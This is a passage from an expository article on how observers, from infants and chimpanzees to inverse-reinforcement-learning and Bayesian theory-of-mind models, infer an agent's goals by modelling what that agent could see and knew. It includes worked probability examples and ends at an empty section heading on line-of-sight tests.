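# Whether an AI System Can Infer Another Agent's Goals by Taking Its Perspective

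## What it means to infer a goal from another agent's point of view

Goal inference means working out, from an agent's behaviour and circumstances, what it is trying to bring about. People do this constantly, and infants manage a simple version before they can talk. An AI system that assists people needs some form of it too, because if it misreads what a person wants, it will help with the wrong thing. Psychologists have studied the problem for decades, in apes as well as in children. Computer scientists study a version called inverse reinforcement learning, which uses an agent's observed behaviour to estimate the reward function the agent appears to be pursuing. In both fields, the problem is complicated because an agent acts on its own understanding of the world, and the observer may know more, less, or something different.

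Suppose a person comes to a table, takes an apple and eats it. A slice of cake is also on the table, behind a screen, and an observer sitting to one side can see both. If the person knew about the cake, her choice is evidence that she would rather have an apple than cake. If the screen hid the cake from her and nobody had mentioned it, she chose between an apple and nothing, so the observer learns that she wanted something to eat but almost nothing about how she feels about cake. Her movements and the items on the table are the same in both cases, so an observer who considers only what was on the table will conclude both times that she prefers apples to cake.

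A goal is the state of affairs an agent is trying to bring about. A preference is a ranking of one option over another, and an observer can know an agent's goal without knowing its preferences. Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, tested a proposal that infants cannot carry an agent's earlier goal over to a situation with new options unless they know how the agent ranks those options. The nine-month-olds in their study expected the agent to keep pursuing its earlier goal even without knowing this ranking. Likewise, an observer of the apple scene can infer that the woman is trying to get the apple, regardless of what she knew. But the observer has to consider what she knew to infer whether she wants an apple in particular or just something to eat, which anyone who wants to help her needs to know.

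Access is what an agent was in a position to perceive or learn before it acted, and a belief is what the agent takes to be true. An observer usually has to infer beliefs from access, because it can observe what was on a screen, in the agent's line of sight or said within earshot, but not the beliefs themselves. Ignorance differs from false belief. A person who never had access to a cake may have no belief about it. If she saw the cake an hour ago and someone has eaten it since, she has a false belief that it is still there, which the observer knows to be wrong.

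Perspective-taking is working out how a situation looks to another agent, or what that agent knows about it, when this may differ from the observer's own view. The developmental psychologist John Flavell and his colleagues divided visual perspective-taking into two levels. Moll and Meltzoff (2011) explain in *Perspective-Taking and its Foundation in Joint Attention* that a child at level 1 knows what another person can and cannot see, and a child at level 2 also knows how the other person sees it. A 1974 test of level 1 used a card with a different animal on each side. The experimenter showed the child both sides, then held the card between them so that the child saw one animal, such as a dog, and the experimenter saw the other, such as a cat. The experimenter then asked what each of them saw. Most children aged two and a half or older got both answers right.

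The usual example of level 2 is a digit lying flat on a table, which is a 6 from one side and a 9 from the other. Moll and Meltzoff split this level again. They hold that children can recognise how something looks to someone else by about three, but grasp that the same thing can look different from different places only at about four and a half. Research of this kind goes back to 1956 and the three-mountains task of Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder, in which children of various ages had to judge what another agent could see from its own position (Cole, Millett and colleagues, 2020, *Perspective-Taking*). The apple scene requires only level 1, since what matters is whether the person could see the cake from her chair, not how it looks from there.

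Theory of mind is the broadest of these terms. Premack and Woodruff (1978), who introduced it, said that an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because the states can't be observed directly and because the inferences can be used to predict what others will do. In most later tests, the observer is given an agent's goal and false belief and has to predict where the agent will go. To infer a goal, the observer instead works backwards from the agent's action, and has to work out the agent's belief as well.

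### Three routes to a goal

An observer can infer a goal from an action by recognising a familiar pattern. We can tell that someone patting her pockets at a locked door is looking for a key without reasoning about her mind, because we know how such scenes usually end. Premack and Woodruff discussed this possibility for their chimpanzee and called it associationism. On this account, an animal that sees an incomplete but familiar sequence picks whatever completes it. A language model's training text contains a very large number of such sequences, so familiar cues may be enough for it to infer many goals. These cues fail when the situation is new, or when it looks ordinary but what the agent knows differs from the usual case.

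Another way is to interpret the action using what the observer knows about the world. György Gergely and Gergely Csibra based an account of infant understanding on this idea. In their experiments with colleagues in the 1990s, infants watched a shape on a screen jump over a barrier to reach another shape. The experimenters then removed the barrier and showed the infants the shape making the same jump and the shape going straight across. Twelve-month-olds looked longer at the jump, which no longer served any purpose. Infants tend to look longer at what they did not expect, so if they had merely grown used to the jump, they should have looked longer at the straight path. Nine-month-olds have shown the same pattern, as have infants of six and a half months in some versions of the experiment.

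Gergely and Csibra explained this by proposing that infants relate an action, an end state and the constraints of the situation using the assumption that agents reach their ends efficiently. Given the action and the constraints, the infant can look for the end state that would make the action sensible. This scheme includes no mental states, so the infant need not suppose that the shape believes anything about the barrier. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) treat efficiency as part of a wider principle of rationality and add a second expectation, consistency, which is that an agent's actions should fit its mental states.

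An observer can infer an agent's goal by assuming that it acts efficiently, and this works well when the two know the same things, as they mostly do in everyday life. It fails in the apple example because they don't. The observer knows that a cake is within easy reach, and so concludes that an agent who reaches past it for an apple must want the apple more. The reasoning is sound, but it starts from what the observer knows instead of what the agent knows.

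The remedy is for the observer to ask, as before, which goal would make the action sensible, but to answer using what the agent knew instead of what the observer knows. Only this method requires perspective-taking, and it is harder than it sounds. *The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking* describes an experiment by MacPherson and Moore that shows the difficulty. An adult and an infant were both familiar with two toys. A third toy was new to the infant, and a fourth was new to the adult but familiar to the infant. The adult then asked excitedly for a toy. Nineteen-month-olds chose the one that was new to the adult. Thirteen-month-olds made an egocentric error and chose the one that was new to themselves.

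In an earlier experiment by Tomasello and Haberl, twelve-month-olds chose correctly. But those infants knew all the toys equally well, so their own experience did not favour a wrong one. An experiment can show whether an observer is using its own view or the other agent's only if the two views conflict.

That suggests a criterion for the whole subject. Hold the action and the world fixed and change only the agent's access. If an observer infers goals from the agent's point of view, the inferred goal should change, and it should change in the right direction. With the apple, the answers come out like this:

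| What the observer reads the action against | Person could see the cake | Screen hid the cake from her |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar cues | She wants the apple | She wants the apple |
| The observer's own knowledge | She prefers apples to cake | She prefers apples to cake |
| The person's knowledge | She prefers apples to cake | She wants something to eat; her view of cake stays open |

The direction of the change matters because an observer might respond to the screen arbitrarily. Hiding the cake should return the observer to its earlier estimate of her tastes, by an amount that can be calculated exactly. It should not persuade the observer that she secretly prefers cake. If the screen hides an empty plate, the change in what she can see has no bearing on her choice, so the observer's answer should not change.

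### A chimpanzee and an actor's problem

The experiment that opened research on theory of mind was about goals, though false belief later became the standard test. Premack and Woodruff showed four thirty-second videotapes to one chimpanzee, Sarah, who was fourteen and had a long history of cognitive testing. In each tape, a man in a cage tried to get bananas that were out of reach overhead, out of reach beyond the bars, beyond a box that blocked his arm, or beyond a box weighed down with cement blocks. The trainer froze each tape on its last five seconds, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed the solution, and left the room to avoid giving away the answer. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem with the cement blocks.

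Every problem scene contained the same objects, so matching objects in the photographs to objects on the tape would not have helped Sarah. A second series used problems that did not involve food. The actor was locked in a cage, shivered beside a heater that was not working, or had an unplugged phonograph or a hose that was not attached to the tap. Sarah made no mistakes when the photographs showed quite different objects. When she had to choose between three states of the same object, such as an intact, a twisted and a broken key, she made one error in twelve choices.

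This record is hard to explain unless Sarah thought the actor had a goal. Premack and Woodruff wanted to claim that she also credited him with knowing how to achieve it. They recognized that she might instead have put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would have done there, which is close to what philosophers later called the simulation account of mindreading. Premack and Woodruff called this empathy and described it as a theory of mind restricted to purpose, with no inference about what the other knows.

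To test whether empathy explained Sarah's choices, Premack and Woodruff filmed the banana problems again with two different men: Keith, her favourite trainer, and "Bill", an acquaintance for whom she showed no affection. Sarah chose the good outcome for Keith all eight times. She chose it for Bill only two times out of eight, and otherwise picked photographs of a failure or a mishap, such as Bill falling over the box. A follow-up that controlled for her liking of particular photographs gave a similar result. Since her choices depended on who the actor was, Premack and Woodruff concluded that empathy could not explain them. That conclusion is reasonable, but the likeliest reading, which they offer themselves, is that Sarah picked what she wanted to happen to Bill, in which case her choices tell us little about what she thought he knew.

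Premack and Woodruff's direct test of whether the chimpanzee Sarah attributed knowledge to others was inconclusive. Sarah watched a four-year-old girl and a woman face the same six tasks and chose the correct solution five times out of six for each. She may have missed a difference between them. But Premack and Woodruff later recalled that children of four and a half can do all six tasks, so the girl and the woman may not have differed. In the banana films, Sarah and the man saw the same bananas and the same box. The films never varied what he could see, so Sarah could have succeeded using only her own knowledge of the scene.

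The paper describes an experiment that would meet the criterion, though in 1978 it was still running and had no results. A chimpanzee faces a hundred containers, one of them baited. A trainer in a red hat, who saw the baiting and knows which container is right, always points to a wrong one. A trainer in a green hat, who stood at the back of the chimpanzee's room during the baiting, can only guess, so he is nearly always wrong too. If the chimpanzee came to resent the first trainer but tolerate the second, it would be attributing different intentions to much the same behaviour, based on what each trainer had been able to see.

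Thirty years later, Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed the evidence and found solid support for the claim that chimpanzees understand others' goals, perceptions and knowledge, but no evidence that they understand false beliefs. Discover Wildlife has since reported a study that challenges the finding on false beliefs. In that study, apes anticipated that a man would search for an object where he had last seen it, although the apes knew it was gone. The man's goal was obvious, and the apes had to predict where he would look, so the study is evidence about whether apes understand beliefs and only indirect evidence about whether they infer goals from actions.

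### Infants and the hidden object

In a study published in 2007, Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon did vary access, testing infants aged twelve and a half months. They built on a procedure Amanda Woodward introduced in 1998, in which an infant watches an agent repeatedly reach for one of two objects. The experimenter then swaps the objects' positions, and the agent reaches either for the same object in its new place or for the other one. An infant who has concluded that the agent prefers the original object should look longer when the agent reaches for the other one.

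Infants might also look longer because they have come to associate the hand with one toy and react to any change. *The Development of Infants' Use of Novel Verbal Information* explains the usual control, in which only one object is present during the first phase. The hand goes to the same toy just as often, so an association would form just as well. But the infant has no basis for inferring a preference, since the agent may be reaching for that toy only because there is nothing else to reach for. Infants in this condition tend to look equally at the two later events.

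Luo and Baillargeon kept both objects visible to the infant but varied whether the agent could see the second one. In one condition she could see it through a transparent screen, and in another an opaque screen hid it from her but not from the infant. The infants treated her reaches as a sign of preference only when the screen was transparent. When it was opaque, they responded much as infants do when there is only one object. The experiment has the same structure as the apple and cake example, with toys in place of food, and the infants' responses match the bottom row of the table.

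The infants seem to have tracked which objects the agent knew about, with sight as one source of that knowledge. In a further condition, the agent herself put the second object behind the opaque screen before she began reaching. She could no longer see it, but she knew it was there, and the infants again took her reaches to show a preference. This counts against the possibility that they used a rule about screens or about the agent's line of sight. A determined sceptic could still say that they only registered which objects she had dealt with before.

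Researchers disagree about how much understanding such evidence shows in infants. Looking times show that an infant expects something, but not what produced the expectation, and Baillargeon and colleagues discuss alternative interpretations of findings like these in their review. Moll and Meltzoff credit a child with level-1 perspective-taking only if the child can specify, in words, by gesture or by acting on a request, exactly what the other person can see. Partly for this reason, they date the ability to about two years of age, well after the age of the infants in the screen experiment.

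### The missing definition

Some of this disagreement comes from the concept itself. Cole and colleagues complain that after some sixty years of research there is still no formal description of what it means to represent another's viewpoint. In their example, people are asked how a picture looks to a man who views it through a red filter. They answer "red" and may feel that they have taken his perspective. But if he looks through a red and a blue filter together, most people cannot say what colour he sees. So perhaps they were only applying what they know about red filters and never had his view.

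Cole and colleagues want a theory of visual perspective-taking to deal only with vision, and to distinguish what an agent sees from what it knows. They also propose that if an effect persists when something blocks the agent's line of sight, or when a chair replaces the agent, it doesn't depend on the agent's visual perspective. Experiments that block the line of sight have so far given conflicting results.

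The distinction between seeing and knowing matters less for goal inference than it does for vision science. A person who chooses the apple after hearing about the cake from a friend is in the same position as one who saw the cake. The criterion of changed access also does not depend on the observer's method. An observer can meet it by picturing the table from the person's chair, or by reasoning in words that the screen is opaque and she arrived late. The criterion can therefore be applied to infants, apes and computer programs, but it leaves open what goes on inside them. Mathematics can supply part of the missing definition. Once a modeller describes the agent as something that makes observations, forms beliefs and then chooses, its point of view is the information on which the choice depends.

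## How the inferred goal changes when the agent's knowledge is modelled

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to earn reward. Researchers usually model the problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes earlier rewards count for more. An algorithm can use these to calculate a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every state. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the agent's behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed this problem for an agent that behaves optimally. In *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu,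 Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023), the analyst uses the states, the actions, the transition function and a set of observed trajectories to look for the reward function.

A university lecture by Oh, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, goes through the condition that a reward function has to meet if it is to explain the behaviour:

Σ T(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here s is the current state, a₁ is the action the agent took and a is any alternative. T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a leads from s to a next state s′, and V(s′) is the total reward the agent can expect from s′ onwards. Both sums run over all possible next states. The reward function fits if, in every state, the chosen action leads to states at least as good, on average, as those any alternative would lead to.

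This condition uses the observer's own knowledge of the true state of the world, s, and of what actions really do, T, so it suits an agent that knows both. In the apple scene, s includes the cake whether or not the screen hid it, and reaching for the cake counts as an alternative. Every reward function that meets the condition therefore rates the apple at least as highly as the cake.

Since people do not always act optimally, many researchers use a probabilistic version:

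Pr(R | actions) ∝ Pr(actions | R) × Pr(R)

R is a candidate reward function. The prior, Pr(R), is how probable the observer thought it before seeing anything. The likelihood, Pr(actions | R), is how probable the actions would be if the agent were pursuing R. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to": the observer multiplies prior by likelihood for each candidate, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The likelihood usually comes from a rule that makes better actions more probable without making them certain:

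Pr(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts sensibly afterwards. When α is zero the agent acts at random, and when α is large it almost always picks the best action. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) call this the Boltzmann agent model in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, and point out that it appears in both Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and early Bayesian work on theory of mind. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning applies the same exponential form to whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory ζ is proportional to exp(R(ζ)), where R(ζ) is a weighted sum of features of the states it passes through. The algorithm adjusts the weights until they reproduce the observed behaviour.

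These rules allow for slips, but only random ones, unrelated to what the agent failed to see. If a woman reaches past a cake for an apple, an observer using these rules can conclude only that she likes apples better or that she slipped, even if she never knew the cake was there.

Cognitive scientists reached nearly the same formula from research on infants. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, put Gergely and Csibra's account into mathematical form. They called the computation inverse planning, and treated inverse reinforcement learning as another name for it:

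Pr(Goal | Actions, Environment) ∝ Pr(Actions | Goal, Environment) × Pr(Goal | Environment)

In Baker and colleagues' first experiment, sixteen participants watched a dot, introduced as an alien, move through a maze with three marked goals. The film paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a gap in the central wall offered a short cut to goal B. When the dot went round the wall despite the gap, both the participants and the model rated B less likely than when the wall was solid. Baker and colleagues describe this as a counterfactual inference, because an agent heading for B would have gone through the gap.

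That inference holds only if the dot knew about the gap. If it did not, it would have taken the same detour to reach B, so the detour would not be evidence against B. The 2009 model cannot represent this possibility because it covers only the special case in which the agent has full perceptual access to its environment, so that its beliefs match the environment. The paper outlines a more general model, with perceptual access and belief as separate variables, but does not implement it.

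### Putting beliefs into the model of the agent

The general model needs an agent that can be wrong. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, provides one by adding two components to the ordinary kind: a set of observations the agent might receive, and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent no longer acts on the state itself. It acts on a belief, which assigns a probability to each state that might be the true one, and it revises this belief as observations come in. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, had already proposed a framework for attributing beliefs and desires jointly. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, then set out a model that also covers what the agent perceives. For an agent that looks once and acts once, the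 formula is:

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the apple scene |
|---|---|---|
| S | The situation, including where the agent is | An apple, a cake, a screen and the woman's chair |
| P | The percept, or what the agent sees | An apple alone, if the screen hides the cake |
| B₀ and B₁ (together, B) | The agent's beliefs before and after the percept | How likely she thinks it is that there is a cake |
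| D | The agent's desires, as a utility for each outcome | How much she likes apples and cake |
| A | The action | She takes the apple |

The last factor, Pr(B₀, D, S), is the observer's prior over combinations of starting belief, desire and situation. Pr(P | S) describes what the agent would see in that situation, which Baker and colleagues calculate from the region with a clear line of sight to the agent. Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) describes how a rational agent would revise its starting belief after seeing this. Pr(A | B₁, D) is the probability that an agent with that revised belief and desire would take the action. It uses the same exponential rule as before, with a small penalty for each step the agent walks.

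The factor for the action does not include the situation S, so S can affect the agent's choice only through what the agent perceives and comes to believe. In standard inverse reinforcement learning, the choice depends directly on the true state. If the agent sees everything, B₁ puts all its probability on the true situation and the two approaches agree.

### The apple and the cake in numbers

The apple and cake example needs only a small version of the formula. Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 0.5 that the woman prefers apples and 0.5 that she prefers cake. If she knows about both, she takes the one she prefers with probability 0.9. If she knows about only one, she always takes it. The observer sees her take the apple.

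If she could see the cake, someone with her choice would take the apple with probability 0.9 if they prefer apples and 0.1 if they prefer cake. Multiplying each by the prior of 0.5 gives 0.45 and 0.05, so the probability that she prefers apples is 0.45 out of 0.50, or 0.9. If the screen hid the cake and she didn't know it was there, she would have taken the apple whatever her tastes. Both likelihoods are then 1, so the probability that she prefers apples stays at 0.5. An observer who assumed she knew about the cake, and then learns about the screen, should go from 0.9 back to 0.5.

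The observer often cannot tell whether she knew. If the probability that she knew is one half, independent of her tastes, the observer has four combinations of knowledge and taste to weigh.

| She prefers | She knew of the cake | Prior | Probability of taking the apple | Prior × likelihood | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | Yes | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.30 |
| Apples | No | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
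| Cake | Yes | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.03 |
| Cake | No | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The two rows for apples add up to 0.63. This is lower than 0.7, the midpoint between 0.9 and 0.5, because her taking the apple is also evidence about what she knew. A person who knew about the cake might well have taken it, so the probability that she knew falls from one half to one third. Inferring beliefs and desires jointly also links her knowledge and her tastes in the observer's reasoning. If a friend now mentions that she much prefers cake, the observer should conclude, with a probability of 0.91, that she did not know there was any.

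An agent's false belief can distort the inference more than ignorance can. Now the food is in two closed boxes. The woman watches the cake go into the left box and the apple into the right, and while she is out of the room someone swaps them. She comes back, opens the left box and finds the apple. She thought she was opening the cake box, which she would do with probability 0.1 if she prefers apples and 0.9 if she prefers cake, so the correct probability that she prefers apples is 0.1. An observer who assumes she chose what she got will repeat the first calculation and wrongly arrive at 0.9. An observer who gives a probability of q to her having seen the swap should answer 0.1 + 0.8q. At q = 0.5, the observer learns nothing about her tastes from her opening the left box.

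More data will not correct an observer's mistake about what the agent knew. Suppose the woman takes the apple on three days, each time with a cake behind the screen that she doesn't know about. An observer who assumes she knew will raise the probability that she prefers the apple from 0.9 to more than 0.99, when it should stay at 0.5. The mistake biases every inference in the same direction, whereas random slips tend to cancel out over many observations.

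### The food trucks

Baker and colleagues tested their 2017 model by comparing it with human judgements of a simple scenario. A hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spaces. From the door he can see the Korean truck in the near space, but a building blocks his view of the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, then turns back and eats at the Korean truck. People who watched this judged that he liked Mexican food best, Korean next and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. Because the Mexican truck was absent, an observer who considered only the trucks present would have missed his goal.

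The first experiment used 73 such scenarios, which differed in the layout, the trucks on campus, the student's starting point and his path. Sixteen people from MIT's subject pool rated on a seven-point scale how much the student liked each truck. They also rated what he had believed about the far space before he set out. Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with their own model and three rivals. TrueBelief assumes that the agent knows the true state of the world, as standard inverse reinforcement learning does. NoCost models the agent's beliefs but assumes that walking takes no effort. MotionHeuristic leaves out mental states and predicts the ratings from weighted cues, such as whether the agent moved towards a truck.

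| Model | Correlation with ratings of desire | Correlation with ratings of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 |

TrueBelief was bound to fail at inferring beliefs because it assumes that the student's beliefs match the facts. Its weaker result on desires matters more here, because it shows that leaving out his ignorance also distorted the estimate of what he wanted. If he had already known what was behind the building, his walk there and back would have served no purpose, so the model can only treat it as noise.

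The figure of 0.91 is weaker evidence than it looks, because ratings of desire differed mainly between seven broad types of scenario, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far space and coming back. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios had almost no correlation with the desire ratings (0.07) and some correlation with the belief ratings (0.28). The motion cues also predicted beliefs about as well as the full model did, although they used ten fitted weights and their predictions mostly fell into two clusters. The animation showed participants the area the agent could see at each step, so the experiment is good evidence that people use another's view when they infer desires, but not that they can work out that view for themselves.

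A second experiment reversed the task. Its 176 participants, recruited online, knew the agent's preferences and had to infer the state of the world. Three food carts, Afghani, Burmese and Colombian, stood to the north, west and east. The agent liked Afghani best, then Burmese, then Colombian, but the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed. In one scenario, the agent sees what is in the north, goes far enough to see what is in the west, then comes back and eats in the north.

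The participants could not see any of the carts, yet they overwhelmingly chose one arrangement. The northern cart cannot be Afghani, because the agent would have stayed if it was open and would not have returned if it was closed. It cannot be Colombian either, because he would settle for that only after finding both of the others closed, and he never looked east. It must therefore be Burmese. If the Afghani cart were in the east, he would have gone to check, so it must be in the west and closed. Across all scenarios, the full model's correlation with people's answers was 0.91, compared with 0.63 for TrueBelief, 0.61 for the motion cues and 0.46 for NoCost.

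All these figures measure agreement with human judges, not accuracy about an agent, because the student was an animation with no real desires to check the inferences against. Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, observe that researchers usually tested models of this family on constructed scenes, often choosing the parameters that gave the best correlation. They recorded real people steering through mazes under different kinds of uncertainty, for instance with four exits whose colours stayed hidden until they came into view, and scored each model on how well it predicted the person's behaviour. A full model that allowed for every kind of uncertainty quickly needed too much computation to solve exactly, and was not necessarily accurate. Switching between simpler models, each with its own assumptions about what the person did not know, took less computation and predicted behaviour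 better.

### Inverse reinforcement learning for agents who get things wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning can in principle handle all of this. In *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe inferring mental states from behaviour as equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning, provided we model other people's minds roughly as reinforcement learners. They add that current frameworks do not properly account for the limits on people's information, thinking and time. Several groups have tried to include those limits by changing the model of the agent while keeping Bayes' rule, or the maximum-likelihood fit used in its place.

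Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe an agent by five things: its initial belief p(s), its utility function U, its type Y, the strength k with which it discounts the future, and its noise level α. They write θ for the whole bundle and infer it in the familiar way:

Pr(θ | actions) ∝ Pr(actions | θ) × Pr(θ)

In one of their examples, Beth takes a long route to a vegetarian café. The shorter route passes a doughnut shop, so she may be avoiding temptation, or her choices may just be noisy. Evans and colleagues then suppose that a noodle shop is closed and that Beth may not know it, so she may have set out for noodles. If she was confident that the shop was open, her route is evidence that she likes noodles a great deal. If she did not think it was open, her liking for noodles did not affect her route, and the observer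 learns nothing about it, as with the hidden cake.

The model represents temptation by discounting more distant outcomes. An outcome d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its value, so a nearby treat can outweigh a better meal further away. An agent that does not foresee this effect on its own choices may head for the café and end up eating doughnuts. For an agent that ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, the model inferred a 0.59 probability that it preferred the café, whereas a model without temptation infers a preference for doughnuts. In an experiment, 120 people who knew that the agent was fully informed and had seen it choose the café before gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved temptation.

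An agent may also know exactly where it is but be wrong about what its actions will do. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) note that earlier work used the real world's transition function, and they replace it with the one the agent believes in. For example, people tend to underestimate inertia, so someone landing a simulated spacecraft may brake too late. Judged by the real physics, the pilot seems careless or seems to want to crash, but braking then may be close to the best choice given what the pilot expects to happen.

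The person first performs several tasks whose goals are given to the algorithm, which searches for the T that makes the observed actions most probable. The algorithm then uses that T to infer the person's goals on new tasks. A single training task would not be enough, because a T in which every action leads straight to that task's goal would explain anything the person did.

In a simulated grid world, some agents had mistaken beliefs about the effects of their actions. Standard maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning could not recover these agents' rewards when it used the real dynamics, but recovered them accurately when it used the dynamics inferred from their behaviour. Reddy and colleagues also had twelve people play the game Lunar Lander, and the inferred dynamics explained the players' actions better than the real dynamics did. An assistant program could then infer from each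 command where the player was trying to go next, and carry out the action that would take the craft there.

Reddy and colleagues could separate beliefs from goals because they had tasks with known goals. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) estimates both from the same behaviour, which can be ambiguous. An agent may take an action because it values the result highly or because it is too optimistic about getting that result. Wei and colleagues reduce the ambiguity with a prior on how accurate the agent's picture of the world is likely to be, and they set the prior's strength with a number λ. This helps to some extent, although behaviour alone provably leaves goals underdetermined.

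Agents in a team may lack knowledge of one another. Wu and colleagues simulated a search-and-rescue mission in which each of two partners has to work out what the other is trying to do. Their method first estimates, step by step, how likely each partner would have considered various candidate goals for the other, then infers the rewards. The results depended heavily on the list of candidates. When the list included goals opposite to the teammates' real ones, the algorithm did not converge.

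An agent model can also leave out the limits on an agent's planning. Alanqary and colleagues showed people an agent in a maze of locked doors that used its keys carelessly and could no longer reach the red gem it wanted. People recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door. The Boltzmann model's inference shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key. A model in which the agent plans only a few steps ahead agreed much better with the human judges, with a correlation of 0.87 over all sixteen scenes. In this model the agent and the observer have the same knowledge of the maze, so the observer has to consider how far ahead the agent was planning rather than what it knew.

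A Bayesian theory-of-mind model can also assume that the agent knows everything. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), a player looks for keys in closed boxes. The player knows what is in each box, but the observer does not. The model includes the player's belief at every step, but Ying and colleagues set that belief equal to the true state. This is enough for their purpose, because a player who needs a blue key and walks past a box has shown that the box does not hold one. The model's inferences agreed closely with people's ratings of the player's goals (0.93) and of statements about her beliefs (0.92), but the model could not account for a player who was wrong about what the boxes held.

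An inference uses the agent's point of view if its likelihood makes the action depend on what the agent believed rather than on the true state. The name of a method does not reliably indicate whether it does this.

### How false-belief tests differ

In the best-known false-belief test, which Mao and colleagues describe, Sally puts her toy in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves it to a box, and Sally comes back. The tester asks a child where Sally will look for the toy, then asks two control questions: where the toy is now and where it was at the start. A child who answers "in the basket" to the first question and gets the control questions right understands that Sally's belief is out of date.

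In the notation of the 2017 model, the story fixes Sally's desire, D, since everyone knows that she wants her toy. The child works out her belief, B₁, from what she saw, then runs the model of the agent forwards to predict her action, A.

In a variation of the story, Anne also puts a book in the basket after moving the toy out. A newcomer who knows where everything is and what Sally saw, but not what she wants, watches her come in and go straight to the basket. The basket's actual contents suggest that she wants the book, but she believes the toy is still there, which suggests that she wants the toy. To infer her goal from her action, the newcomer has to ask how likely each possible goal was to send her to the basket. Some systems now attempt this kind of inference on text and video. The usual false-belief question does not require it, so a system could answer every such question correctly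 without weighing one goal against another.

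## Working out what the other agent can see

To infer what a woman at a table believed and wanted, an observer must first work out what she could see. In Baker and colleagues' 2017 model, this is called the percept, and the rest of the inference depends on it. A program with a map of the scene can calculate the percept using basic geometry. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, has only a picture, so it must also work out the layout of the scene.

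The calculation starts with where the agent is and which way it is facing. Call its position p and its heading θ, the angle between the direction it faces and the direction the observer faces. The agent can see an object if the object lies within its field of view and nothing opaque stands on the straight line from its eyes to the object. Zhou and Kong (2026), in *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion*, write the field-of-view condition like this:

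|α| ≤ Φ / 2

Here α is the angle between the agent's heading and the line to the object, and Φ is the width of the agent's field of view, for instance 120 degrees. Level 1 requires only this condition and the check for obstacles.

Level 2 also requires the layout of the scene from where the agent is. To get it, the observer converts the position x of each object into the agent's own coordinates:

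x′ = R(−θ) (x − p)

Subtracting p puts the agent at the centre. The rotation matrix R(−θ) turns the scene until the agent's heading points straight ahead. Zhou and Kong use a special case of this formula, in which the object being located is the observer.

Suppose the woman is two metres in front of the observer and facing it, so θ is 180 degrees. The apple is one metre ahead of the observer and half a metre to its right. The formula puts the apple one metre ahead of the woman and half a metre to her left. The angle α is about 27 degrees, within the limit of 60 degrees on each side, and nothing blocks her view, so she can see the apple. The cake is the same distance away on her right, also within her field of view, but the screen blocks her line of sight to it, so her percept contains only the apple.

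The formula gives only positions, so to work out that a 6 on the table looks like a 9 to her, the observer has to apply the same rotation to the shape of the digit. People seem to handle visibility and appearance differently. Góral, Ziarko and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Recognition*, summarise research in which adults judge what someone can see by quickly checking the line of sight, but need more effort and something like mental rotation to judge how things look from there.

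### Which goals require which level

Many inferences that depend on perspective, including the one in the apple scene, need only level 1 perspective-taking. The same is true of the food trucks and the infant experiments with a hidden toy, because the observer only has to know which options the agent was aware of.

Level 2 matters when an agent picks something out by how it looks or where it lies from the agent's own position. Suppose a courier stops at a parcel lying flat on a table, and an observer across the table sees the number on the label as a 6. If the courier sees a 9, the courier has come for parcel 9, and the observer will infer the wrong goal by relying on its own view. The same problem arises when a person asks for the cup on the left. Size can also mislead, since a nearby block can look larger than a bigger one farther away, as Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Asking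 What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*.

In terms of the 2017 model, level 1 determines which objects are in the percept and level 2 what they look like there. A system could therefore fail at level 2 and still draw the right conclusion about the apple. This matters because the most discouraging results on vision-language models concern level 2.

### Tests of line of sight

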